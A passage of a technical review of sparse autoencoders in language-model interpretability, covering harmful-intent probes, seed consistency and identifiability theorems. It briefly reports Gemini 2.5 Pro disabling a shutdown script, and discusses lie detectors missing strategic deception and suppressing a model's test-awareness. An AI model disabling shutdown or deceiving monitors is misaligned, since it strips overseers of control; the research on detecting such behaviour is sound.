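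Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak comparison may explain. The Anthropic researchers took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, whereas most probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also took the maximum, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes combine tokens too, using a learned weighting.

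SAEs did better at finding faults in data. One latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a widely used test of grammatical judgement. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of CoLA's sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on 25% of them. When the researchers checked, an ordinary probe also led them to the faulty labels, so finding them did not strictly require an SAE. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, which had learned from the bad labels.

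### Why the test cannot say what went wrong

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may be a loose mixture of many concepts rather than a basic concept for the model, or a category that depends on the labellers' judgement. In either case, even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it. Or the model may have the concept, or a few simple concepts that make it up, but the SAE failed to learn them properly. The dictionary may also contain the right concepts alongside the accidental patterns, with nothing to make a sparse probe select the right concepts. The team guesses that the cause is a mix of these.

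A small model shows why the probing results can't choose between the first two. Suppose that harmful requests come in many kinds, such as fraud and stalking, and that a request of kind $i$ adds $z\,d_i$ to the activation, where $z$ is its strength. Suppose also that the directions $d_i$ have a part in common:

$$d_i = 0.6\,h + 0.8\,e_i,$$

where $h$ and all the $e_i$ are perpendicular and have length one. We can then write the same activation in two ways:

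$$z\,d_i = (0.6z)\,h + (0.8z)\,e_i.$$

On the left, the model has a separate concept for each kind of harm and none for harmful intent itself, and the directions happen to point partly the same way. On the right, harmful intent is its own concept, with direction $h$, and a second concept represents the kind of harm. The activations are identical, so we can't tell which description is true from data of this sort, however much we collect.

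An SAE will learn the left-hand version, because one coefficient of size $z$ has a smaller sparsity penalty than two whose sizes add up to $1.4z$. Its dictionary will have an atom for each kind of harm. A sparse probe can then learn only the kinds that appear in the training data, and will miss new ones. A dense probe trained on enough kinds will tend to learn $h$, which they all share, so it will work on new kinds too. This is the pattern that Smith and colleagues saw. It appears whichever description is true, so it doesn't show whether the SAE is right and harmful intent is not basic to the model, or the SAE has missed the concept that mattered.

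Other evidence could distinguish the two readings. If the activations sometimes encode harmful intent without any particular kind of harm, some of them lie along $h$ alone, and only the right-hand description represents those with a single atom. Researchers could also check whether later layers respond to $h$ itself. The probing test includes neither check. The reconstruction loses information, so the dictionary is incomplete, but the missing part could be $h$ or some rare kind of harm.

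SAEs can miss concepts that are present in the activations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from a known dictionary and trained classifiers to detect one of its factors. They left certain combinations of factors out of the training data and tested the classifiers on those combinations. With the true dictionary and an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each activation, accuracy on the new combinations stayed at about 97% even with 10,000 factors. SAEs had no consistent advantage over probes on the raw activations. Running the search algorithm on the SAE's own dictionary did not help much, because many of that dictionary's atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

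This is the best evidence among these studies that finding the right atoms would help in practice. But the researchers built their data to satisfy $x = Dz$, with the target factor as one of the atoms, so the experiment assumes what is still in question for Gemma. Their linear probes also failed on new combinations, whereas DeepMind's probe was nearly perfect on new disguises, so the two tests probably measure different difficulties. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a classical dictionary learning method averaged 95.8% over eight text classification tasks, against 95.6% for a probe on raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. Those tasks did not involve any change between the training and test data.

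Smith and colleagues say that in hindsight they are much less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a dense probe out of distribution, and Kantamneni and colleagues allow that the "true" features might give only a mild advantage. If so, a failed probing test is weaker evidence of a poor dictionary than it first seems.

### Proxy tasks and the simplest method first

Smith and colleagues describe their probing results as disheartening, but not enough on their own to change their research direction. They changed direction because other groups had found similar results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, while SAEs had few clear successes, mostly on simple concepts. They made SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

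In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed a general approach based on this experience. The team had once aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It now recommends starting from a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, and choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal.

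The team draws its main argument from its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how well they traded reconstruction error against sparsity. Looking back, the researchers say they could not tell what a lower error meant, how low it had to be, or what an SAE with that error could do. They learned more from a few tests on proxy tasks. SAEs did not beat the simpler method of adding a single direction to the activations, even at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, where SAEs might have been expected to do well.

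The essay's other main rule is to try the simplest method first and develop a complicated one only when simple ones have failed. In one study, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down came first, the model always complied, so they didn't go on to examine its internals.

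This approach reflects a doubt that Smith and colleagues had expressed in March. Some interpretability work assumes that a network contains a definite set of concepts people can understand, and tries to find it. Smith and colleagues thought that SAEs were far from finding such a set, and were not sure that one exists. The later essay suggests that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. If this is right, a theorem that guarantees finding the true features may describe only the readable part of the network, while one that guarantees only consistency would be less affected.

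DeepMind's team would not rule out a method with an identifiability theorem. It is happy with complex methods that demonstrably work, and thinks ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged like everything else, by whether it helps with tasks. The main objection to this test in the essay's discussion is that important discoveries are hard to plan. One commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it, but thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas.

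The essay also warns that its own method can fail, because a researcher who optimises too hard for a proxy task will fit its quirks. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only when a model states in its reasoning that it is about to lie. Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The essay advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal, and to test on different data. Probes that learned the phrasing of harmful requests failed in this way, and their developers could have caught the problem by following this advice. The advice is harder to follow for deception by future models, because nobody has a sample of the relevant data. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy carries over only if researchers have ruled out the explanations that would fail elsewhere,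 and their reply is strongest in this case.

### Known and unknown concepts

The negative results also all come from tasks where the researcher knows the concept in advance, as Peng, Movva and colleagues point out in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026). Probing starts from a concept and labelled examples of it, steering from a concept to bring out, and unlearning from knowledge to remove. They argue that SAEs do better when the task is to find an unknown concept, meaning one the researcher could not have named as the answer beforehand, even if it is familiar.

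One of their examples is a study of news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis. Another example is Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, researchers found an active latent for "rabbit", the word the model would later use to end the second line. They concluded that the model plans its rhymes, and confirmed this by intervening on its activations.

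Peng and colleagues explain the difference in two ways. First, an SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction can't contain more information about a known concept than the activation does. This gives a probe on the activation the advantage. Second, an SAE's errors do less damage when its latents only suggest concepts than when they serve as classifiers. Once a latent leads researchers to suspect that a topic attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for that topic directly and check, without using the latent again.

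The distinction accounts well for the results on plain detection, steering and unlearning. It also fits the one success in the harmful-intent test, since nobody on the team had been looking for question marks. It explains the results under changes in the data less well. The hope was that discarding information would help by removing accidental patterns, so an SAE's loss of information does not explain why its probes generalised worse. The distinction also does not cover Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that ordinary probes could uncover the same faults in datasets, which is a discovery task. They do acknowledge that a probe reveals only one overall direction, whereas an SAE can separate several patterns at once.

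For this kind of discovery, it matters less whether a dictionary is unique or true. A concept that holds up when researchers check it against the data is a real finding, whichever dictionary it came from. But this check covers only the concepts found with the SAE. A researcher looking for unknown bad behaviour in a model also needs to know that the SAE hasn't missed anything important. If harmful intent had been the unknown concept in DeepMind's test, no single latent of the original SAE would have captured it.

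## Retraining the same method, and the proposal to require consistency

Retraining an SAE, changing only its random starting weights, can show whether the first run missed something. If the second run finds concepts that the first lacked, the first run's dictionary was incomplete. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tried this and found that more than half of the latents did not reappear.

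### Two runs, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so comparing the two dictionaries requires matching the latents in one to those in the other. For this they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, here cosine similarity. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder's directions (the rows of $W$). They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the similarity was at least 0.7 in both.

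By this rule the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With a larger SAE of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The similarities fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of latents paired with nearly unrelated ones. Paulo and Belrose call latents in the second cluster orphans.

The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, so a few more runs would probably not have collected every latent.

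Some of the orphans were easy to interpret, so they were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its machine-written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10 and responded to something else. Shared latents had better scores on average, but an auditor who trained only the second SAE would have had no latent for those citations and no way of knowing that one was missing.

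Overlap rose with longer training but fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once. The effect of dictionary size is discouraging because a large enough dictionary might have been expected to contain every feature. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

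Paulo and Belrose's results rule out treating one run as the complete list, but they don't show that no such list exists. They attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves). Two runs can stop at different local optima even if a single best solution exists.

### The case for a consistency score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they argue that high consistency is attainable with the right kind of SAE and the right settings, and that researchers should report a consistency score for every dictionary, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. One reason they give is that a researcher who retrains an inconsistent SAE has to interpret its latents all over again. Another is that people who steer a model with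 a latent, or remove knowledge by switching one off, already assume that the latent doesn't depend on the random seed.

Their score is the average cosine similarity between paired atoms, under the best one-to-one pairing. If $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the atoms of two dictionaries of size $m$, it is

$$\text{score}(D, D') = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|d_i^\top d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

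where $\pi$ ranges over all pairings. The score is 1 when the dictionaries differ only in the order, sign and length of their atoms, so it measures the agreement that the definition of statistical identifiability asks for. It compares atoms only, and two SAEs with matching atoms can still assign different codes to the same activation.

Song and colleagues first tried it on artificial data, where the true atoms are known. They drew 16 random atoms in eight dimensions, built each of 50,000 activations from three of them, and trained SAEs with 16 latents. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 when compared with the true atoms, and SAEs with the penalty on the sum of the coefficients scored 0.63. The latter are known as ReLU SAEs, after the function $\sigma$ in their encoder.

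The gap is wider than it looks, because two sets of sixteen random directions in eight dimensions overlap a good deal. By a rough calculation, two unrelated dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAEs may have learned almost nothing about the true atoms.

The score between two TopK runs rose during training along with the score against the truth, and the two ended at similar values. Song and colleagues take this as a reason to use agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery when the truth is unknown. But the two scores differed when the SAE was the wrong size. With 160 latents for 80 true atoms, the score against the truth was 0.95 and the score between runs was only 0.77, because the spare latents ended up different in each run. With 80 latents for 800 true atoms, the scores were 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 between runs. Song and colleagues think language models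 resemble this last case, with far more concepts than any dictionary has latents.

They also trained SAEs on real activations, with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B. Their headline figure of about 0.80 comes from the TopK SAEs, which scored 0.82 and 0.79. Chance explains almost none of this, since two unrelated dictionaries in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations would score roughly 0.15. The figure is somewhat inflated, though, because they tried several sparsity settings for each kind of SAE and reported the highest score.

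They also tested whether paired latents mean the same thing. GPT-4.1 described each latent and then rated, from 1 to 10, how similar the two descriptions in each pair were. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or less, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total. So a close match between atoms usually means a reader would give the two latents the same label.

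A low similarity score can overstate how much two runs disagree about which concepts are present. In one pair with a similarity of at most 0.34, both descriptions were about the word "yellow" and the rating was 9. The two SAEs may have represented the same concept with different atoms, or split it up differently.

Consistency also depended on how often a latent was active. The average similarity was 0.51 among the rarest latents in the Pythia SAE, which were active at most about twice per million tokens, and 0.96 among the most frequent. An overall score of 0.80 is therefore least informative about rare concepts, and any plan a model had to deceive its users would presumably be rare in ordinary text.

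### The theorem behind the proposal

Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to be consistent. It starts from the *spark condition*. A dictionary $D$ meets this condition at sparsity $k$ if no two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries rebuild the same activation:

$$Df = Df' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'.$$

Equivalently, any $2k$ atoms must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible only if $2k$ is at most $n$, the number of entries in the activation. When that holds, almost any randomly chosen dictionary meets the condition.

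The condition makes the code unique when the dictionary is known. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that it can make the dictionary unique too. For any $m$ and $k$, there is a set of

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse codes with the following property. Take any dictionary that meets the spark condition and use it to turn these codes into activations. Then any other dictionary of $m$ atoms that rebuilds all the activations exactly, with at most $k$ atoms for each, must be the original one with its atoms reordered and rescaled.

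The size of $N$ comes from a counting argument. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose a group of $k$ atoms. Suppose the data contain $k\binom{m}{k}$ varied activations from each group. A rival dictionary also has only $\binom{m}{k}$ groups, so at least one rival group must represent $k$ or more of these activations. Those activations span the original group's space, so the rival group must span the same space. When two original groups share exactly one atom, their spaces meet only along that atom's line, which lets the argument move from groups to single atoms.

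To apply the result to SAEs, Song and colleagues need a reason to think that a trained dictionary meets the spark condition. They use what they call the round-trip property. If $E$ is the encoder, the property is that encoding a rebuilt activation returns the code it was built from, so that $E(Df) = f$ for every code $f$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries. The spark condition follows in one line. If $Df = Df'$, then

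$$f = E(Df) = E(Df') = f'.$$

They then show that a TopK SAE has the round-trip property if it reconstructs its training data perfectly and every possible $k$-sparse code is the code of some training activation. Under these conditions, any $k$-sparse code $f$ is the code of some training activation $x$, and perfect reconstruction means that $Df = x$, so $E(Df) = E(x) = f$.

The proof is correct, but no SAE with more atoms than dimensions can satisfy its premise if $k$ is at least 2. Take a code with the value $s$ on latent $i$ and $t$ on latent $j$. Before the TopK step, the encoder gives latent $i$ the value

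$$s\,(WD)_{ii} + t\,(WD)_{ij} + b_i.$$

The round trip requires this to equal $s$ for all positive $s$ and $t$, which is possible only if $(WD)_{ii} = 1$, $(WD)_{ij} = 0$ and $b_i = 0$. This has to hold for every pair of latents, so $WD$ would have to be the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $D$ maps codes into only $n$ dimensions, so $WD$ has rank at most $n$. An SAE's one-pass encoder therefore always makes some errors when the dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions ($m > n$).

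Despite this gap, there are other reasons to expect the spark condition to hold. As noted, almost any dictionary meets it if $2k \le n$. Hillar and Sommer's original theorem also requires it only of the dictionary that produced the data, whereas Song and colleagues' version requires it of both dictionaries.

The number of samples is a more serious obstacle. For the artificial data, with 16 atoms and three active at a time, the theorem calls for

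$$3\binom{16}{3}^2 = 3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$$

activations. Song and colleagues used 50,000, about a nineteenth of that. A dictionary with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, which is small by current standards, would need

$$40\binom{4096}{40}^2 \approx 4 \times 10^{194},$$

or roughly $10^{195}$. For their own SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms and 20 active, the number is about $10^{133}$, and they trained on $5 \times 10^8$ tokens. No collection of text could come close.

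The dictionary may still be unique with less data, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, not a necessary one. In the artificial experiment, a TopK SAE found nearly the right atoms with far fewer. Hillar and Sommer also argue that a large enough random sample typically gives a unique factorisation, so the codes need not be specially chosen. But below the sufficient number, the theorem doesn't establish whether the dictionary is unique, so it can't explain why the TopK SAEs scored 0.97 or justify expecting any particular score on a language model.

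It also assumes that both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, which SAEs on language models never do. In an experiment on GPT-2 described below, a TopK SAE with 64 active latents left about 11% of the variance in the activations unexplained. With that much error allowed, many different dictionaries could fit equally well.

The remaining guarantee is fairly modest. The theorem shows that sparsity can make a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions unique, a possibility some researchers had dismissed. It also suggests where to expect uniqueness to fail, such as when $k$ is large relative to $n$ or when some atoms are nearly linear combinations of a few others. Evidence that a given SAE is consistent has to come from retraining it.

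### Whether TopK makes SAEs more or less consistent

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs shared fewer latents between seeds than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on two other models. In a third comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many SAEs with different seeds. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated the probability that another run contains an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if this happens in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it happens in at most 5%.

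| Study | Model and dictionary size | What the number measures | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | GPT-2 | Share of latents with the same partner by atom and by encoder, similarity at least 0.7 in both | Lower | Higher |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average similarity of paired atoms | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 | Average similarity of paired atoms | 0.79 | 0.57 |
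| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Share of stable latents, about 60 active per token | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The measures are not interchangeable. An average similarity of 0.80 could mean that every atom has a partner at 0.80 and passes a threshold of 0.7, or that 78% of the atoms match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.1. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter still because the encoder has to match too.

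But the choice of measure probably does not explain why the ranking reversed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared atoms only, as Song and colleagues did, and still found ReLU SAEs more stable. They varied the threshold, and the ranking stayed the same. They also replaced nearest-neighbour matching with one-to-one pairing, and the matched latents were almost identical.

Dictionary size does not explain the reversal either. Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 latents, the same number as Song and colleagues on Pythia-160M, but agreed with Paulo and Belrose. Size probably does account for part of the gap between Paulo and Belrose's 30% and Song and colleagues' 0.80, since the 30% comes from a dictionary eight times as large.

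The most likely remaining explanation is that the groups trained their ReLU SAEs differently. Many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE were dead or almost never active, with similarities close to zero. If half the latents were dead and scored 0.1, and the live ones scored 0.85, the average would be about 0.47, the figure Song and colleagues report. In Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, so very few can have been dead. No study has compared SAEs trained with both recipes, so this explanation is still a guess. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sensibly suggests discarding collapsed latents before comparing runs and reporting several measures side by side.

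The choice of $k$ also matters. Song and colleagues' best TopK SAE on Pythia had $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 80. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much steeper drop at higher values on Pythia-70m. About 64% of the latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents at $k = 256$ were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 entries, so 256 is the largest $k$ at which the spark condition can hold. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect instability near this value, though the drop may have other causes.

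So TopK SAEs are not inherently more consistent, and the ranking of methods depends on how people train them. *Aligned Training* (2026) supports this, reporting that a change to the training method raised agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

The ReLU SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison had the best consistency score, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK SAEs of about the same sparsity. Choosing an SAE by consistency alone would therefore have meant choosing one that left out more of the activations. Song and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which a $k$ that is too small gives a dictionary that is consistent but incomplete.

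Most of these numbers are probably a little too high as measures of reproducibility. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues point out that this makes the runs easier to match, and they don't know how much of the stability would remain if the order changed.

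### What the unstable latents are

Inconsistency would matter much less if the latents that change from run to run were unimportant. Gerasimov and colleagues studied this using 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. Roughly half of the latents were stable and a tenth unstable, with the rest in between. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

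The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which removed more activity in total. This still made the reconstruction only slightly worse, while switching off the stable latents made it much worse. They saw the same pattern in GPT-2's next-token predictions when they fed the altered reconstruction back into the model.

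Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. Typical substring descriptions were of words that start with "Tro" or contain "cran". Stable latents more often tracked phrases, such as "no longer", or the role a word plays in a sentence. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

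These findings are reassuring for anyone who wants a general picture of a model, but less so for anyone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour. A latent that is active on one token in a million barely affects the average reconstruction or prediction, however much it matters on that token. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an unimportant latent from one that is important only occasionally.

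Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the directions behind the unstable latents really disappear from one run to the next. They took the atoms of the unstable latents in one SAE and found a subspace, with fewer dimensions than the full activation space, in which most of them lie. This subspace fitted the unstable atoms of another SAE almost as well as that SAE's own subspace did. The unstable atoms from different runs therefore tend to lie in nearly the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ.

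They built artificial data to check that this could happen. The true dictionary had 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Each activation was a sum of eight atoms. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general atoms almost perfectly in every run. The latents covering the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered roughly the same plane.

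The spark condition predicts this result. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition fails for every $k$ above 1, and the theorem does not apply to those 20 atoms. If language models store some families of related concepts this way, those families will be hard to identify however carefully one trains the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one way instability can arise, and have not shown that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

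This suggests treating an unstable latent as part of a group. The model may represent something in that region, while the particular concept in the latent's description may depend on the seed. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, takes a similar approach. Its paired atoms had an average similarity of only about 0.35 across seeds. The paper treats the dictionaries as different but equally valid decompositions, and relies instead on a measure of where causal effects are located, which stayed stable when the underlying networks were retrained.

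The stable latents could have a related problem, because in a crowded region a latent might pass the threshold of 0.7 by matching a neighbouring atom that stands for something else. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the matched latents were active. Across tokens, a stable latent's activations typically had a correlation of 0.90 with those of its best match and at most 0.03 with those of its second-best match. The match was closest in the most crowded regions. This is good evidence that stable latents are the same in different runs, although, as Lim and colleagues say, it doesn't show that they play the same causal role in the model.

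Consistency also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which legibility had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though machine-written descriptions could still score well. They tested only one model this way, but the result is a better argument for reporting consistency than Song and colleagues' theorem.

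Retraining many times takes a lot of compute, and a classifier may reduce the need for it. Lim and colleagues trained a simple one to predict from a single run which latents were stable, with an AUROC of 0.87. The most useful predictor was how close an atom lies to its nearest neighbours. To the researchers' surprise, atoms in crowded regions were more likely to recur. A classifier fitted on one small model worked nearly as well on larger models of the same family and somewhat less well on GPT-2. Fitting the classifier still requires retraining SAEs several times.

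Researchers can also use the repeated runs to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, so consistency need not reduce accuracy if there is enough compute for several runs. But this procedure keeps the latents that appear in most runs, so a rare concept that appears in only one run in ten, like the Supreme Court citations in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, would be among the first removed.

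## A training algorithm with a proof that it recovers the features

Retraining an SAE can show that its features are reproducible, but not that they are correct. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) propose a new way to train SAEs and prove that a simplified version of it finds every true feature when the activations follow their statistical model. They believe theirs is the first SAE training algorithm with such a proof. The uniqueness theorem behind the consistency proposal concerned dictionaries that already fit the data perfectly, whereas this proof follows the SAE's weights through training.

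### Which features count as the true ones

Chen and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of a few features, each with one meaning. In their example, a model has to predict the word "burglary" from a sentence that mentions a muddy footprint and a broken window, and the activation at some layer combines the two clues, each with its own direction and strength. In the notation used so far, $x = Dz$, where $D$ has $m$ atoms, usually more than the $n$ entries of $x$. The coefficients in $z$ can't be negative, because the opposite of a feature's direction would often stand for a different or contradictory concept.

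This alone does not make the features unique, so they add four conditions:

- An activation contains at most a fixed number of features, however many the model has in total.
- When a feature is present, its coefficient is large enough on average to matter.
- No two features occur together often. Of the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other one is far below $1/\sqrt{m}$.
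- Any two atoms are nearly perpendicular.

If the activations meet these conditions, any other dictionary that also meets them and rebuilds the activations exactly must contain either the same atoms, up to order, length and a small error, or a finer version of them, in which a group of atoms adds up to one of the originals. The equivalence class therefore includes *feature splitting*, in which an SAE breaks one concept into several pieces. But splitting is not always harmless, because an auditor who mistakes one piece for the whole concept will miss the cases that the other pieces cover.

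A rough calculation suggests where the threshold of $1/\sqrt{m}$ comes from. Suppose we could average all the activations that contain feature $i$. The average has a large component along atom $i$ and a small one along every other atom, at most $\rho$ if no other feature is present in more than a share $\rho$ of these activations. If the atoms have length one and are nearly perpendicular, the unwanted components add up to a vector no longer than about

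$$\sqrt{m\rho^2} = \rho\sqrt{m}.$$

When $\rho$ is far below $1/\sqrt{m}$ this vector is negligible, and the average points along atom $i$.

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three per activation. The share of features their algorithm recovered fell sharply as $\rho$ approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 6%, so the condition matters in practice as well as in the proof. For a model with 65,536 features the threshold would be 0.4%, which ordinary concepts easily exceed. For example, if a model had one feature for dogs and another for terriers, both would be present whenever the text was about terriers.

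DeepMind's test left open whether harmful intent is a feature of its own, and the conditions exclude this case too. If it is a feature, it is present whenever fraud is. If there is only a feature for each kind of harm, the directions for any two kinds have a cosine similarity of 0.36 in the small model given earlier, which is far from perpendicular. The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover either dictionary, so it can't be used to choose between them.

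### Training by firing rate

An ordinary SAE controls sparsity through a penalty or TopK, which only indirectly determines each latent's firing rate, or how often it is active. Chen and colleagues set the firing rate directly because they observed that a latent reliably learns a feature when its firing rate matches how often the feature occurs in the data. The conference version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), calls this "neuron resonance".

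The match can be loose. For data in which every feature occurs with about the same frequency $f$, the 2025 version gives the range of firing rates $p$ that allow recovery as

$$f \ll p \ll \min\left\{f^{(1+h_\star^2)/2},\; nf\right\}.$$

The quantity $h_\star$ grows as the coefficients vary more in size. If $f$ is one in 10,000 and $n$ is 1,536, the rate can range from 0.0001 up to, at best, 0.01. Above this range, activations without the feature swamp the ones that contain it. In simulations, recovery mostly succeeded where the formula predicted, and it also succeeded in some settings outside that range.

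The training method, *bias adaptation*, uses the offset $b$ that each latent adds before the SAE sets negative values to zero. Lowering the offset makes the latent active less often. All offsets start at zero, and training repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm scales a batch of activations to length one and computes every latent's value before the cut-off at zero.
2. It updates the SAE's other parameters to lower the reconstruction error. There is no sparsity penalty, and the offsets stay as they are.
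3. After every 50 updates, it works out each latent's recent firing rate and its largest recent value.
4. If a latent's rate is above its target, the algorithm lowers the offset by a small fraction of that largest value, but never below $-1$.
5. If a latent is active on fewer than one activation in a million, the algorithm raises its offset, but never above zero. This revives latents that have died.

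The target works as a ceiling, because the algorithm does not adjust a latent whose rate lies between one in a million and the target. The limit of $-1$ lets latents for very common features exceed the target, and several latents in the experiments exceeded the highest target.

One target can't suit both common and rare features, so the full method, *Group Bias Adaptation*, divides the latents into equal groups with different targets. By default there are ten groups, with targets falling from 0.1 to 0.001. In simulations where half the features were rarer than the rest, the single-target version did much worse once the rare features occurred less than about 0.3 times as often as the common ones. The grouped version still learned a good part of the rare features when that ratio was below 0.1. The lowest target may be too high for safety work, because by the formula a feature present in one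 token in a million needs a target well below 0.001, even in the most favourable case.

### What the theorem assumes

The recovery theorem says that, with high probability, every true feature ends up with a latent of its own whose direction is almost exactly the feature's, after a fixed number of training steps. It requires all of the following:

- The activations equal $Dz$ exactly and meet the four conditions above, and every code $z$ has length one.
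- The entries of the atoms are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, so the atoms point in random directions.
- Every feature occurs nearly as often as the most common one. The permitted ratio is a power of $\log m$.
- Every feature is strong in a reasonable share of the activations that contain it. Here $h_i$ is the strength that feature $i$ reaches in such a share, and $h_i^2$ must be much larger than $\log\log m/\log m$.
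- All latents have the same negative offset, chosen so that the firing rate $p$ falls in the range given earlier.
- The learning rate is above a minimum that depends on the offset and the number of activations.
- The SAE has at least about $m\,(1/p)^{1/h_i^2}$ latents, for the weakest feature $i$.

The proof depends on the last requirement because every latent starts in a random direction. With enough latents, each feature will by chance have one that starts much closer to it than to any other feature. That latent is active more often on activations containing its feature, so each update pulls it closer to the feature, and a few steps are enough.

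The number of latents this takes is enormous. Suppose there are 65,536 features and every activation contains three of equal strength, so that $h_i^2$ is 1/3. The firing rate can then be at most about $m^{-2/3}$, and the SAE needs at least

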